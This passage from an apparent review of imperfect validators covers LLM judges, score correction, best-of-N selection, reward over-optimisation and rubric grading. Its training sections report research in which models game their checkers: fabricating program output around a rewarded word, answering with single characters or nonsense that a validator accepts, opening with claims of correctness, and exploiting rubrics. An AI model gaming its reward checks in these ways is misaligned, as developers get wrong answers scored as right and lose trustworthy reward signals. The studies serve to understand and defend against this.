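UQ shows that this can happen in practice. The o3 pipeline accepted about 49 of the 435 wrong exam answers, or 11%. At that rate, it should have accepted at least 11% of the answers to UQ's unsolved questions, even if every answer was wrong. It accepted only 193 of 4,000, or 4.8%, so the formula would give the models a true accuracy of −28%. The pipeline must have been stricter on the unsolved questions, so its exam error rates can't be used to correct those scores. The problem is obvious here because a negative accuracy is impossible, but if the pipeline had been more lenient on the unsolved questions,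 the formula would have given a believable score that was too high.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparisons between models are especially prone to error because a validator's error rates may differ from one model to another. Suppose two models are both right half the time, but the second writes more convincing wrong answers. The validator accepts 90% of each model's correct answers, but it accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 40% of the second's. It therefore accepts 60% of the first model's answers and 65% of the second's. If a developer corrects both scores using the average false-positive rate of 35%, the estimated accuracies are about 45% and 55%. The correction nearly doubles the gap between the scores, even though the models are equally accurate.

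Even a fairly accurate validator can rank models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the order can be completely reversed. In their example, one model's answers serve as the key for a test of yes-or-no questions, and every tested model correctly answers all the questions that this model does. Any further correct answer contradicts the key and loses a point, so the best model gets the lowest score. They also used answers from Llama-3-70B, which scored 79% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, as the key for ten leading models. The resulting order differed greatly from the true one, though it was not fully reversed.

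In the worst case, a validator that is right 85% of the time can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Uncorrected scores are therefore certain to rank two models correctly only if the models are more than 30 points apart. The validator would have to be right more than 99% of the time to guarantee the correct order for models two points apart.

When a validator chooses the better of two answers, its bias can be impossible to detect from its verdicts alone. If it often chooses the longer answer, it may favour length, or the longer answers may really be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes two ways to tell these explanations apart. The evaluator can collect some trusted labels, or control the presentation and compare paired versions of the answers. Among 15 models tested as judges, the cheap ones strongly favoured longer answers but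 the leading ones did not, so a correction made for one judge may be wrong for another.

### How many human labels a validator can save

A developer could also skip the validator and have people label a random sample of the model's answers. Adding the validator's verdicts makes the estimate more precise, as if the developer had collected more labels. Dorner and colleagues calculated the greatest possible benefit for any unbiased method that uses randomly chosen labels and simple accept-or-reject verdicts. With unlimited verdicts, each label is worth at most

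1 / (1 − *r*²)

labels, where *r* is the correlation between the verdicts and the ground truth. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth at most 133, and making them worth 1,000 would take a correlation of about 0.95.

They then proved that *r*² is at most 0.5 if the validator's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the tested model's answers, so such a validator can at best halve the number of labels needed. For example, if a model is right on 90% of questions and the validator's verdicts are right 85% of the time, the validator makes more mistakes than there are wrong answers for it to find.

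In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies, the benefit stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The benefit was often far smaller, especially on MMLU. Using the judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct, instead of a yes-or-no verdict, helped somewhat but did not raise the factor above two for the strongest models.

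The condition often fails on very hard problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the two-model pipeline's verdicts were right far more often than the answers it judged, so the limit of two does not apply. The general formula still applies, but it gives a factor of only 1.06, compared with 1.6 in the earlier example of a model with 50% accuracy and a validator with a J of 0.6. With a factor of 1.06, 100 human labels plus unlimited verdicts would be equivalent to about 106 human labels alone.

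Dorner and colleagues note that a validator could reduce the number of human labels needed further if judging is much easier than answering, or if developers have enough data to train a specialised validator. Choosing which answers to label can also reduce the number needed. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) estimated how closely a validator's ratings followed people's. They drew 20 random subsets of texts and measured how well the validator's ratings agreed with other models' ratings in each. People then labelled the subset in which this agreement was closest to the agreement on all the texts. Across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection. However, it estimates the correlation between ratings, not the true- and false-positive rates needed to correct a score.

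### Returning the first accepted answer

Instead of scoring a model, a user may want one good answer to a hard problem. The simplest procedure has the generator produce answers one at a time and returns the first that the validator accepts. Each attempt has three possible results:

- **Correct and accepted**, with probability *pt*.
- **Wrong and accepted**, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*.
- **Rejected**, in which case the generator tries again.

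If the attempts are independent, a rejection does not change the chances on the next one. The probability that the first accepted answer is correct is therefore

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This is the precision formula again, and the number of attempts does not appear in it. More attempts make it more likely that the user receives an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct. Iyengar gives the probability of receiving a correct answer within *N* attempts:

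precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*),

where *s* is the probability that the validator accepts any one attempt. The table applies this to a problem with a base rate of 20% and a validator with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.3.

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is correct | User receives a correct answer | User receives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 24% |
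| 2 | 36% | 26% | 38% |
| 5 | 67% | 37% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 40% | 60% |

After ten attempts, the generator has probably produced a correct answer, but the user is still more likely to receive a wrong one. With only one attempt, the validator lowers the chance of receiving a correct answer from 20% to 16%, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer. Iyengar observed the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, where a software agent's first attempt was correct on 32.5% of the tasks, but was both correct and accepted by the language-model validator on only 25.1%.

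More attempts don't change the precision on a single problem, but they can lower it across a set of problems. Suppose the same validator judges answers to equal numbers of easy problems, with a base rate of 50%, and hard problems, with a base rate of 2%. After one attempt at each, 48% of the accepted answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every problem eventually gets an accepted answer, and 39% of these are correct. The share falls because most of the additional accepted answers come from hard problems, where precision is 5%.

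Extra attempts can therefore do harm if wrong answers carry a penalty. Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The original tests decided which program to return, and a much larger set of tests decided whether it was correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost between zero and eight points, and returning nothing earned zero. Even with computing treated as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models and large penalties, it could be zero, meaning the user would do better not to use the model.

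### Weak and strong generators

Developers could save money by running a small model many times if repeated attempts and a reliable check could make up for its weakness. Stroebl and colleagues showed that a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it gets, if the strong model's chance of being correct on a single attempt is higher than the share of the weak model's accepted answers that are correct. On HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

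The difference came mostly from tasks with poor tests. Wrong programs that passed the tests also followed naming and formatting instructions less well than correct ones. A better set of tests would raise the limit, so these experiments do not show that small models can never replace large ones.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had higher rates of false positives, measured as the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Iyengar used the same benchmark but measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which is the false-positive rate as defined here. This rate was lower for weaker models, rising from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because they are shares of different groups of programs.

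Both patterns can hold at once because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to detect. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept only 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

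Validators that give scores have a similar problem, but it is easier to fix. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models with fixed thresholds on answers from two generators, both Llama models. With 16 of the scoring models, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker one's. The pattern disappeared after Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer who replaces the generator therefore has to reset the threshold too.

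### Stricter thresholds and the best of many answers

More attempts can help if the developer also makes the validator stricter. Many validators score each answer, and the developer sets the lowest score to accept. Raising this threshold lowers both *t* and *f*. If *f* falls by a larger proportion than *t*, precision rises, but the generator needs more attempts before the validator accepts an answer. The average number of attempts is 1 / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

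Suppose 10% of attempts at a problem are correct. If a lenient threshold gives *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, the accepted answer is correct 23% of the time, and finding it takes about three attempts. If a stricter threshold gives *t* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.01, the accepted answer is correct 69% of the time, but finding it takes about 34 attempts.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out how far this can go. They use the validator's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. As the threshold rises, both rates usually approach zero, and what matters is the ratio they approach, which is the slope of the curve at its starting point. If this slope is *k*, accuracy approaches

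*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

If 10% of answers are correct, a slope of 20 gives an accuracy limit of 69%, and a slope of 2 gives a limit of 18%. Accuracy can reach 100% only if the validator scores some correct answers above every wrong answer, or if the slope grows without bound.

Another common method, best-of-N, generates a fixed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues prove that it approaches the same limit. For the same average number of attempts, returning the first answer that scores above a suitable threshold is at least as accurate, provided that, as the threshold falls, each additional wrong answer admitted comes with fewer additional correct ones. Best-of-N is still convenient because the developer knows in advance how many answers to generate and can generate them all at the same time.

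When a validator chooses between two answers, the result depends on how well it ranks a typical correct answer against a typical wrong one, but when it chooses among a thousand, the result depends almost entirely on the few answers with the highest scores. A validator can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that one generally can't predict results with many attempts from results with a few. In their tests, the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered school mathematics problems. Two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, were equally useful as validators when they chose among a few answers, but their usefulness clearly differed when they chose among more.

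Measuring a validator's error rates can make some of these predictions possible. Iyengar used 32 attempts per problem to forecast success with a simulated validator at up to 8,192 attempts. Forecasts based on the measured error rates were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, while forecasts that extended the curve of past results were off by 7.6 points. But when a real validator chose the highest-scoring answer on SWE-bench Verified, extending the curve gave more accurate forecasts.

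The best selection method also depends on the problems. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated the answers, choosing the one with the highest combined score from a group of validators gave a correct answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for methods based on accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same combined score gave a correct answer on about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single verdict from one judge.

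### Adding judges or spreading out the attempts

A majority vote among several judges reduces errors only if their mistakes are sufficiently independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading models amount to about two independent votes. Some wrong answers fool most judges, and a majority vote is more likely than a single judge to accept them. Iyengar shows that a vote lowers precision on a problem if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

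On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine judge calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The larger vote lowered the highest achievable precision on 61% of the problems and had almost no effect on the overall success rate. On GPQA, it reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question. A forecast that used the same average error rates for every question predicted a gain of about 10 points, which was too high because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question.

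Generators repeat their mistakes too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of its attempts at 128 competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts at a problem would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a different model helps less than expected because different models often fail on the same problems.

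Someone with many problems to solve can use this pattern to save attempts. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare working on one problem until it is solved with making one attempt at each unsolved problem in turn. A failed attempt suggests that the problem is hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on a different problem. They prove that rotating through the problems produces more correct accepted answers for the same number of attempts, even with an imperfect validator, as long as its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than one (equivalently, J is above zero). The method does not help someone who needs the answer to one particular problem.

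Some systems use a validator after each generation step to choose which partial answer to continue. Small errors can then add up. If each choice has a 98% chance of keeping a correct solution, and the choices are independent, the solution is still correct after 50 steps only about 36% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* examines how such errors grow and whether going back to earlier steps can limit them.

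The best combination of generator, number of attempts, judges and threshold varies so much that Iyengar proposes choosing it with a small pilot test on problems with known answers. On new problems from the same benchmarks, the resulting choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest generator, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For unsolved problems, the pilot would have to use a surrogate dataset.

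## Training a model on a validator's verdicts

Using a validator to choose among a model's answers leaves the model unchanged, but training the model on the validator's verdicts makes any errors the validator rewards more common in later answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters as ground truth and trained smaller scoring models to predict its preferences. When they optimised a generator against one of the smaller models, the scores from the smaller model kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

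Let *d* be the distance between the optimised generator and the original one. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality is approximately

best-of-N: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α reflects the early benefit of optimisation and β the damage from the scoring model's errors. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scoring models and more training data led to better results. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier.

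The same reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate scoring model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data. If people or a model have compared *M* pairs of answers, and the generator may move a KL divergence of *K* from its starting point, the attainable gain grows roughly as

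√min(log *M*, *K*).

Moving much further than log *M* therefore risks over-optimisation with no added gain. More data helps slowly, since raising *M* from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, increases √log *M* by only 40%.

True quality sometimes fails to rise even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning raised its score from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while its true reward stayed near zero. Some imperfect scores cause no decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. Gao and colleagues note that if a score's errors are independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution, true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly.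 True quality eventually fell in their own experiments, so the errors there must have had some other structure.

### When errors are random

Accept-or-reject verdicts can also contain random errors, and Rad and colleagues worked out how these affect group relative policy optimisation, the method that compares several answers to the same problem. Let *w* be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, and let *t* and *f* again be the validator's true-positive and false-positive rates. In the simplest case, the change in *w* follows in three steps:

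1. A correct answer earns J more on average than a wrong one. After the division by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, its average advantage is larger by J/σ.
2. Training shifts the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to this difference and to *w*(1 − *w*). If nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong, there is little to compare.
3. Converting the log-odds back into a share multiplies the change by *w*(1 − *w*) again.

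The result is

rate of change of *w* = −η × (J / σ) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where η is the learning rate. Here σ = √(*a*(1 − *a*)), and *a* is the share of answers that the validator accepts. As long as the generator produces some correct and some wrong answers, the direction of change depends only on J:

- **J above zero:** the share of wrong answers falls towards zero.
- **J equal to zero:** the share has no systematic tendency to change.
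- **J below zero:** the share rises towards one, so the generator unlearns what it knew.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, provided J is positive. Learning can still be much slower on hard problems. For the invented validator from earlier, with a *t* of 0.8 and an *f* of 0.3, the equation gives half the learning speed of a perfect checker when half of the answers are correct. When only 2% are correct, learning is 6.6 times slower than with a perfect checker, and learning with a perfect checker is itself about 46 times slower at 2% than at 50%. If the generator never produces a correct answer, *w* stays at one whatever the validator does.

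They tested the theory by training the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They used a test suite to check whether each program was correct, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. The table shows the results after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
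|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The boundary between learning and unlearning was close to J = 0, as predicted. The runs are weaker evidence about the final outcome, because they ended after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, although in theory wrong answers eventually disappear fastest when there are no false negatives. The equation can explain both. At the start, 87% of the answers were wrong, so the validator without false positives accepted very few. This made σ small and J/σ large, and the equation gives a learning speed 2.3 times that of the validator without false negatives. The advantage reverses once more than half of the answers are correct,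 which never happened in these runs.

All of this assumes that the validator's errors don't depend on what an answer contains. If so, nonsense is as likely to pass as a near miss, and the generator can't learn to produce wrong answers that pass more often.

### When errors follow a pattern

When used as validators, language models and fixed rules often make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich added such mistakes to a perfect checker to see how they affect training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The problems were hard enough that each model initially got about 20% right. Training with the unaltered checker raised this to about 90%.

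False negatives only delayed learning, whether they were random or followed a pattern. In one experiment, the altered checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting symbol. The models stopped using the symbol and then improved almost as much as usual. In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of the correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that got past the language detector. Accuracy still rose, after a longer delay. The models could avoid these rejections by changing how they wrote, but that would not have worked if the checker had rejected every answer on a certain topic.

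Random false positives also caused only a delay, but false positives that the models could learn to trigger did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any number close enough to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then received the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from, and accuracy leveled off below the normal level.

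Two other experiments accepted any answer that contained a particular word. With "Certainly", accuracy reached a plateau, because the models mostly went on to reason correctly after writing the word. Accuracy collapsed to almost zero with "python", because the models included the word by writing a short program, which they had no way to run, and making up its output. In the example above, the correct sum is 79.637, but the invented output was about −33.05.

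J does not predict this collapse. The altered checker accepted every correct answer, so its true-positive rate was always 1 and J could not fall below zero, which means that accuracy should not have declined under the equation for random errors. At the start, an ordinary answer was right only about one time in five, so it earned about 0.2 on average, while an answer containing "python" always earned 1. Training therefore favoured code even though code gave worse results. Once nearly every answer contained code, nearly every answer earned 1, and the rewards no longer moved the models back to ordinary answers.

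### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues define a measure of whether the behaviour that comes with a trigger helps or harms the task. They calculate each answer's advantage from the ground truth instead of the faulty verdict, and then average over the answers that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of answers containing the trigger.

In the earlier example, where 4 of the group's 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If a phrase appears in four of the answers, its conditional advantage is about +1.15 when three of those four are correct and −0.58 when all four are wrong.

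The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers (a token is a word or part of a word). The outcome depended mainly on the conditional advantage and how often the phrase appeared before training.

| | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Common at the start** | Usually a plateau | Collapse |
| **Rare at the start** | The phrase spreads along with correct answers, leading to a plateau | The phrase becomes rarer and does little harm |

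A validator that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still lead to a less accurate model. In the experiment that accepted numbers close to the correct answer, the researchers cut the accepted range in half, keeping only the numbers on one side of that answer. This reduced the initial number of false positives, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided range rewarded the models for consistently erring in one direction, which the original range gave them no reason to do.

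A validator's error rates on a fixed set of answers are therefore weak evidence of what happens after hundreds of training steps. Conditional advantage would be more informative, but calculating it requires ground truth and some idea of which features to look for. These experiments also used one arithmetic task, small models and mistakes the researchers chose. A real validator may have many weaknesses, and some may be harder for a generator to find.

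### Mixing in ground truth

A developer who has some true verdicts can use them in part of the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and the unaltered one. Using the unaltered checker in every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but only slowed the collapse caused by a harmful trigger. Using it in every second step prevented that collapse.

In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the training steps it scored had almost no effect on the models, which learned from the remaining steps.

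True verdicts would be expensive for problems without a checker, because experts would have to provide them. Each run had up to 500 steps of 256 answers each, so using true verdicts in every tenth step would require up to 12,800 expert judgments, and using them in every second step would require up to 64,000. A developer could use problems with an answer key for those steps, but these experiments used only one kind of problem, so they don't show whether good habits learned on one kind would carry over to another.

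### Rule-based and model-based checks in mathematics

Real validators can fail in the same way as the planted ones. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, an earlier version of their study of mathematics checkers, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with different checks on its final answers. One check used only rules, which rarely accept a wrong answer but reject some correct ones. The others added a small language model that reviewed every answer the rules rejected. This validator received the answer key, so it only had to decide whether Qwen's answer meant the same thing as the correct one.

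The model trained with the rules alone averaged 55.1% across six mathematics tests. Adding a general model with 1.5 billion parameters as a validator raised the average to 58.3%, because the model being trained now earned rewards for correct answers in unusual forms.

The researchers then trained the validator further, which raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on the answers that the rules had rejected. But after about 450 rounds of training a generator with it, the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's verdicts on samples of the answers showed no such improvement. The generator had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of nonsense, and the validator accepted both. The generator's accuracy then collapsed.

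The best version of the generator from this run, saved before the collapse, averaged 58.1%, nearly as high as with the untrained validator. But the researchers needed a second, more reliable judge to see when to stop training.

They also tested validators directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Some contained only empty symbols, while others opened by claiming that the answer was correct. These openings fooled the validator 22% of the time before its extra training and 35% afterwards. Validators that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict tended to be easier to fool than xVerify, a family of validators that give it immediately. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of deceptive answer. Grading by rubric, with separate criteria for each task, has other weaknesses that a generator can exploit.

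### Filtering examples instead of rewarding answers

A developer can also use verdicts to select training examples. The generator writes many answers, the validator rejects some, and the developer trains the generator to imitate the rest. A rejected answer has no direct effect on the generator, whereas in reinforcement learning it makes similar answers less likely.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how each kind of error affects the trained model. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to programming problems, using hidden tests to identify the correct ones, and kept the number of training examples fixed. When a quarter of the examples were wrong, the model's solve rate on new problems was 1.58 percentage points lower than when all were correct. When they instead discarded three quarters of the correct programs for each problem and filled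 their places from the rest, the solve rate differed from the all-correct result by only 0.03 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

In this experiment, a false positive taught the model to write a wrong program, while a false negative only removed one of several similar correct programs. In another experiment, the benefit of training was nearly proportional to precision. Training raised the share of problems solved by 7.39 points when all the examples were correct, 3.59 points when half were, and 1.89 points when a quarter were.

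False negatives do little harm only if enough correct answers remain. The researchers started with 48 attempts per problem and kept the number of examples for each problem unchanged. If only 2% of attempts at a problem are correct, 48 attempts contain about one correct answer, and a validator that rejects three quarters of correct answers would usually leave no example for that problem.

A check that accepts too much can remove the benefit of training. Zhou and colleagues also had a larger model write complete video games. A lenient check, which only opened and closed each game's project files, accepted 887 of 888 games, but only 73 started without errors. Training on games that passed this check barely changed the share of new games that started properly, which went from 8.8% to 8.6%. Training on the same number of games that passed a strict check raised the share to 13.6%.

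Generating more candidates also did not make up for a weak check. On the programming problems, generating four times as many raised the share solved by 1.62 points when the check required every test to pass. When the check instead selected programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

### Why false negatives cost more as live rewards

Zhou and colleagues then used the verdicts as rewards in group relative policy optimisation. They compared two cases, one with a false-negative rate of 25% and the other with a false-positive rate of 25%, so J was 0.75 in both.

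Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct. A perfect checker would leave the generator unchanged. If a validator wrongly rejects four of them, those four have an advantage of −1.73 and the other twelve have +0.58, so training makes the four rejected answers less likely. Random rejections like these would cancel out on average over many groups, but they make each update noisier. False positives can't affect this group, because it contains no wrong answers.

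With the perfect checker, 48.8% of groups had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. False positives lowered this share to 36.7%, and false negatives lowered it to 14.1%. The model trained with false negatives therefore received the most updates, but many of them made it less likely to write working programs. On the training problems, its programs had an average true score of 0.61, compared with 0.70 after training with the perfect checker.

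On new problems, the model trained with false negatives did 1.9 points worse than the one trained with false positives, but the 95% interval runs from 5.1 points worse to 1 point better. The training signal clearly differs between the two, but it is unclear how that affects what the model can do afterwards.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Rad and colleagues, in which false positives did more harm at the same J. Their generator was wrong most of the time, whereas the programs here scored fairly well. That difference probably matters, because in the learning equation random false positives slow learning more when most answers are wrong, and random false negatives slow it more when most are correct. On hard problems, false positives are therefore usually the greater danger, especially if the generator can learn to trigger them.

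### How much noise can training tolerate?

Researchers disagree about how accurate the verdicts need to be. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. With up to 20% noise, the average reward from the correct tests was within one percentage point of training without noise, and with 30% it was about two points lower. Zhu and Kang (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) found that the model's accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys increased, with no safe level.

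The two studies used very different errors. Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for a whole group of answers at once, which reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, then on average

advantage with noise = (1 − 2*p*) × correct advantage.

At 20% noise, the average update has 60% of its normal strength and is still in the right direction. The researchers also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a mistake in one pass was usually absent from the next. When they reversed 10% of results for individual answers rather than whole groups, the best reward was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise, though they ran some of these settings only twice.

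Zhu and Kang replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written itself, and kept the same wrong keys throughout training. On a problem with such a key, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts one of the model's own mistakes. J is therefore negative on that problem, even if it is well above zero across the dataset, and more training makes the mistake more likely. When all the keys were wrong, the model's rewards were 149% higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to make those mistakes, but its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower.

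Some earlier evidence for high tolerance of noise came from data that was less noisy than it seemed. Rulin Shao's team trained a model on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, and it did nearly as well as one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang later rechecked the wrong keys using GPT-5 Pro, other software and human review of samples, and removed the 16.4% that turned out to be correct. Many problems had more than one valid answer, and the original checker had also failed to recognise equivalent expressions.

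Training on natural human errors also reduced accuracy. In a set of 600 exercises in translating questions into database queries, 62% contained such errors. Models trained on the original set were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on a corrected version. When half the answer keys in mathematics training were wrong, five modified training methods, some designed for noisy rewards, did not consistently recover the lost performance.

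The effect of wrong keys also depends on the model and subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct keys with a model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong keys, most results stayed close to those with correct keys. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. The combinations of model and subject that learned the training problems fastest tended to tolerate the fewest wrong keys. Llama fitted wrong keys almost as quickly as correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising them.

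Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a small loss. Zhu and Kang measured a 1.5% drop when one key in ten was wrong, which others might call close to normal. Plesner and colleagues tested their models on only 90 problems, and their 95% interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points, so their results do not rule out losses of the size that Zhu and Kang found at low noise.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best reward of 0.871 on the real tests, close to the 0.900 from training with the tests themselves. A 4-billion-parameter judge gave only 0.704, although it recognised more than 90% of correct results. The generator trained with the smaller judge reached its best result early and then got worse while the judge's rewards kept rising. On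 problems without a checker, a developer would have seen only the rising rewards. They did only one training run with each judge, so the comparison does not show which of the smaller judge's mistakes caused the decline.

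## Grading by rubric and how training exploits it

A reply to a worried patient can get its facts right and still leave out the one urgent piece of advice. A single accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show what is missing, so developers often give the validator a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task, and ask it whether the answer meets each one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the idea to education. It defines a rubric as an organised set of separate criteria, stated in words, that a grader can check independently.

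### From criteria to a reward

A positive weight marks something the answer should do, and a negative weight marks something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, ignore the minus signs when adding up the weights:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / sum of all weights.

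Suppose a user writes that their 68-year-old father is sweating and has had pressure in his chest for half an hour. The model replies that the cause could be heartburn, a strained muscle or heart disease, that a doctor can check with an electrocardiogram and a blood test, and that the father should book an appointment for the morning.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
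| Says to call an ambulance now | 4 | No | 0 |
| Names at least three possible causes | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Explains which tests a doctor may do | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests taking someone else's medicine | −1 | No | 1 |

The answer earns 6 of 10 points, a reward of 0.6, although following it could kill the father. A reply that said only "Call an ambulance now" would earn 0.5.

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations for testing models. Training takes many more questions, so developers often have language models write the rubrics, sometimes from a good reference answer. Reference answers seem to help. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for one trained on rubrics written without them.

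A rubric can't detect a fault that no criterion mentions. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way an answer could mislead, ramble or sound too certain. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, accounted for 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content accounted for 8.6%.

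### How partial credit helps

Suppose a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", and every answer in a training group breaks at least one of these three rules. A pass-or-fail check rejects them all, so the generator learns nothing from them. A checklist gives 2/3 to an answer that follows two of the rules and 1/3 to an answer that follows one, so training can favour the better answer.

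In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested language-model validators on instructions that a program can check, which gave them ground truth. They trained a small model, Command R7B, with the validators and evaluated it with the program. Its score on IFEval, a test of such instructions, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as validator and to 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Training with the program instead raised it to 88.9%.

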